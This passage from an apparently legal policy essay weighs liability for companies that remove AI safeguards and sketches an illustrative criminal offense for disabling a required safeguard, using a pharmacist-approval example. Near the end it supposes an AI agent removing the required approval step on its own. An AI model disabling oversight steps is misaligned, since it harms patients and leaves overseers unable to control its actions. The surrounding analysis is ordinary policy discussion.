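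Small deployers also complain that they can't assess a language model the way its developer can. A campsite with three employees might have to pay a consultant to document a chatbot that mostly answers questions about its facilities. Such criticism helped defeat Colorado's first AI act, and the EU cited the cost of complying without finished standards as one reason for its delay. Heavy duties on deployers could also favor large companies, which can spread the cost over many more customers.

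The case for wider liability begins with who gains and who loses when a company removes a safeguard. The retailer kept the extra sales, while the customer bore the risk and couldn't see that anything had changed. Competition makes this worse, because a company that keeps an unpopular notice can lose business to one that doesn't. Without some liability, the careless company loses nothing until an accident happens.

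Overcaution is a strong objection to making companies pay for every wrong answer, but a much weaker one to making them check before they remove a working safeguard. The retailer could have compared a sample of marked answers with its manuals in about two hours, then dropped the notice in good faith if it was useless. The burden on small deployers is also modest if the law applies only when they change a safeguard that the developer supplied, since most campsites, for example, would leave the settings alone.

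Wider criminal liability needs more justification. A company that might face prosecution for removing any safeguard would keep bad safeguards, including notices that tire people without helping them. Ordinary negligence law can deal with most chatbots. Criminal law is easier to defend where a safeguard prevents serious harm and a regulator has said in advance that the company must keep it on.

### An illustrative offense

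Environmental law already contains crimes of this kind. Under the U.S. Clean Air Act, a person who knowingly tampers with a required monitoring device can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors don't have to prove the extra pollution made anyone ill.

A similar offense for AI could have the following elements. They are an illustration and don't come from any existing bill.

1. A statute or regulation requires a particular safeguard for a particular kind of AI system.
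2. The accused person or company controls that safeguard.
3. The accused disables it or makes it ineffective.
4. The accused knows that the change will have this effect, and knows the facts that make the safeguard a required one.
5. No exception applies, such as for an equally effective replacement, a test in a properly isolated environment, or an emergency that the accused promptly reports.

Suppose a regulation requires a pharmacist to approve every prescription that an AI agent prepares. A manager who removes the approval step to save time commits the offense that day, whether or not a patient gets the wrong drug. She doesn't need to know that any particular prescription is wrong, so the difficulty about statistical knowledge doesn't arise. She also doesn't need to have read the regulation. She only needs to know that the agent prepares prescriptions and that the pharmacist no longer approves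 them. Similarly, Blake Wills in *Productivity Partners* had to know the facts but not that a court would call them unconscionable.

The words "makes it ineffective" cover safeguards that are in place but don't work. TD Bank's payment rules were on, but their limits were so high that they could hardly ever trigger an alert. Giving a pharmacist one second to approve each prescription would have much the same effect.

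Willful blindness would have a small but useful role. The manager might tell her engineers to make the agent faster, believing they will very probably remove the approval step, and order them not to tell her how they do it. A court could then treat her as knowing about the removal. Having information spread among several teams would be less of a problem than usual, because whoever changes the setting normally knows what it does.

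The offense wouldn't cover an AI agent that removed the step on its own, since nobody would have known about the change. A separate civil rule could require companies to prevent software from altering required safeguards, with fines that don't depend on anyone's state of mind. California's AB 316 already prevents defendants in civil suits from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense. The regulator could encourage companies to look for such changes by waiving the fine for a company that found one through its own checks, reported it quickly and restored the safeguard.

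The offense depends on how its first element defines the duty. A vague duty such as "adequate human oversight" would leave managers unsure what was criminal. A precise duty could become outdated as models improve, so a regulator would need the power to add and remove items from the list. The retailer would commit no offense by removing its notice, because no law required the notice, and the customer in the van would still have to rely on his negligence claim.
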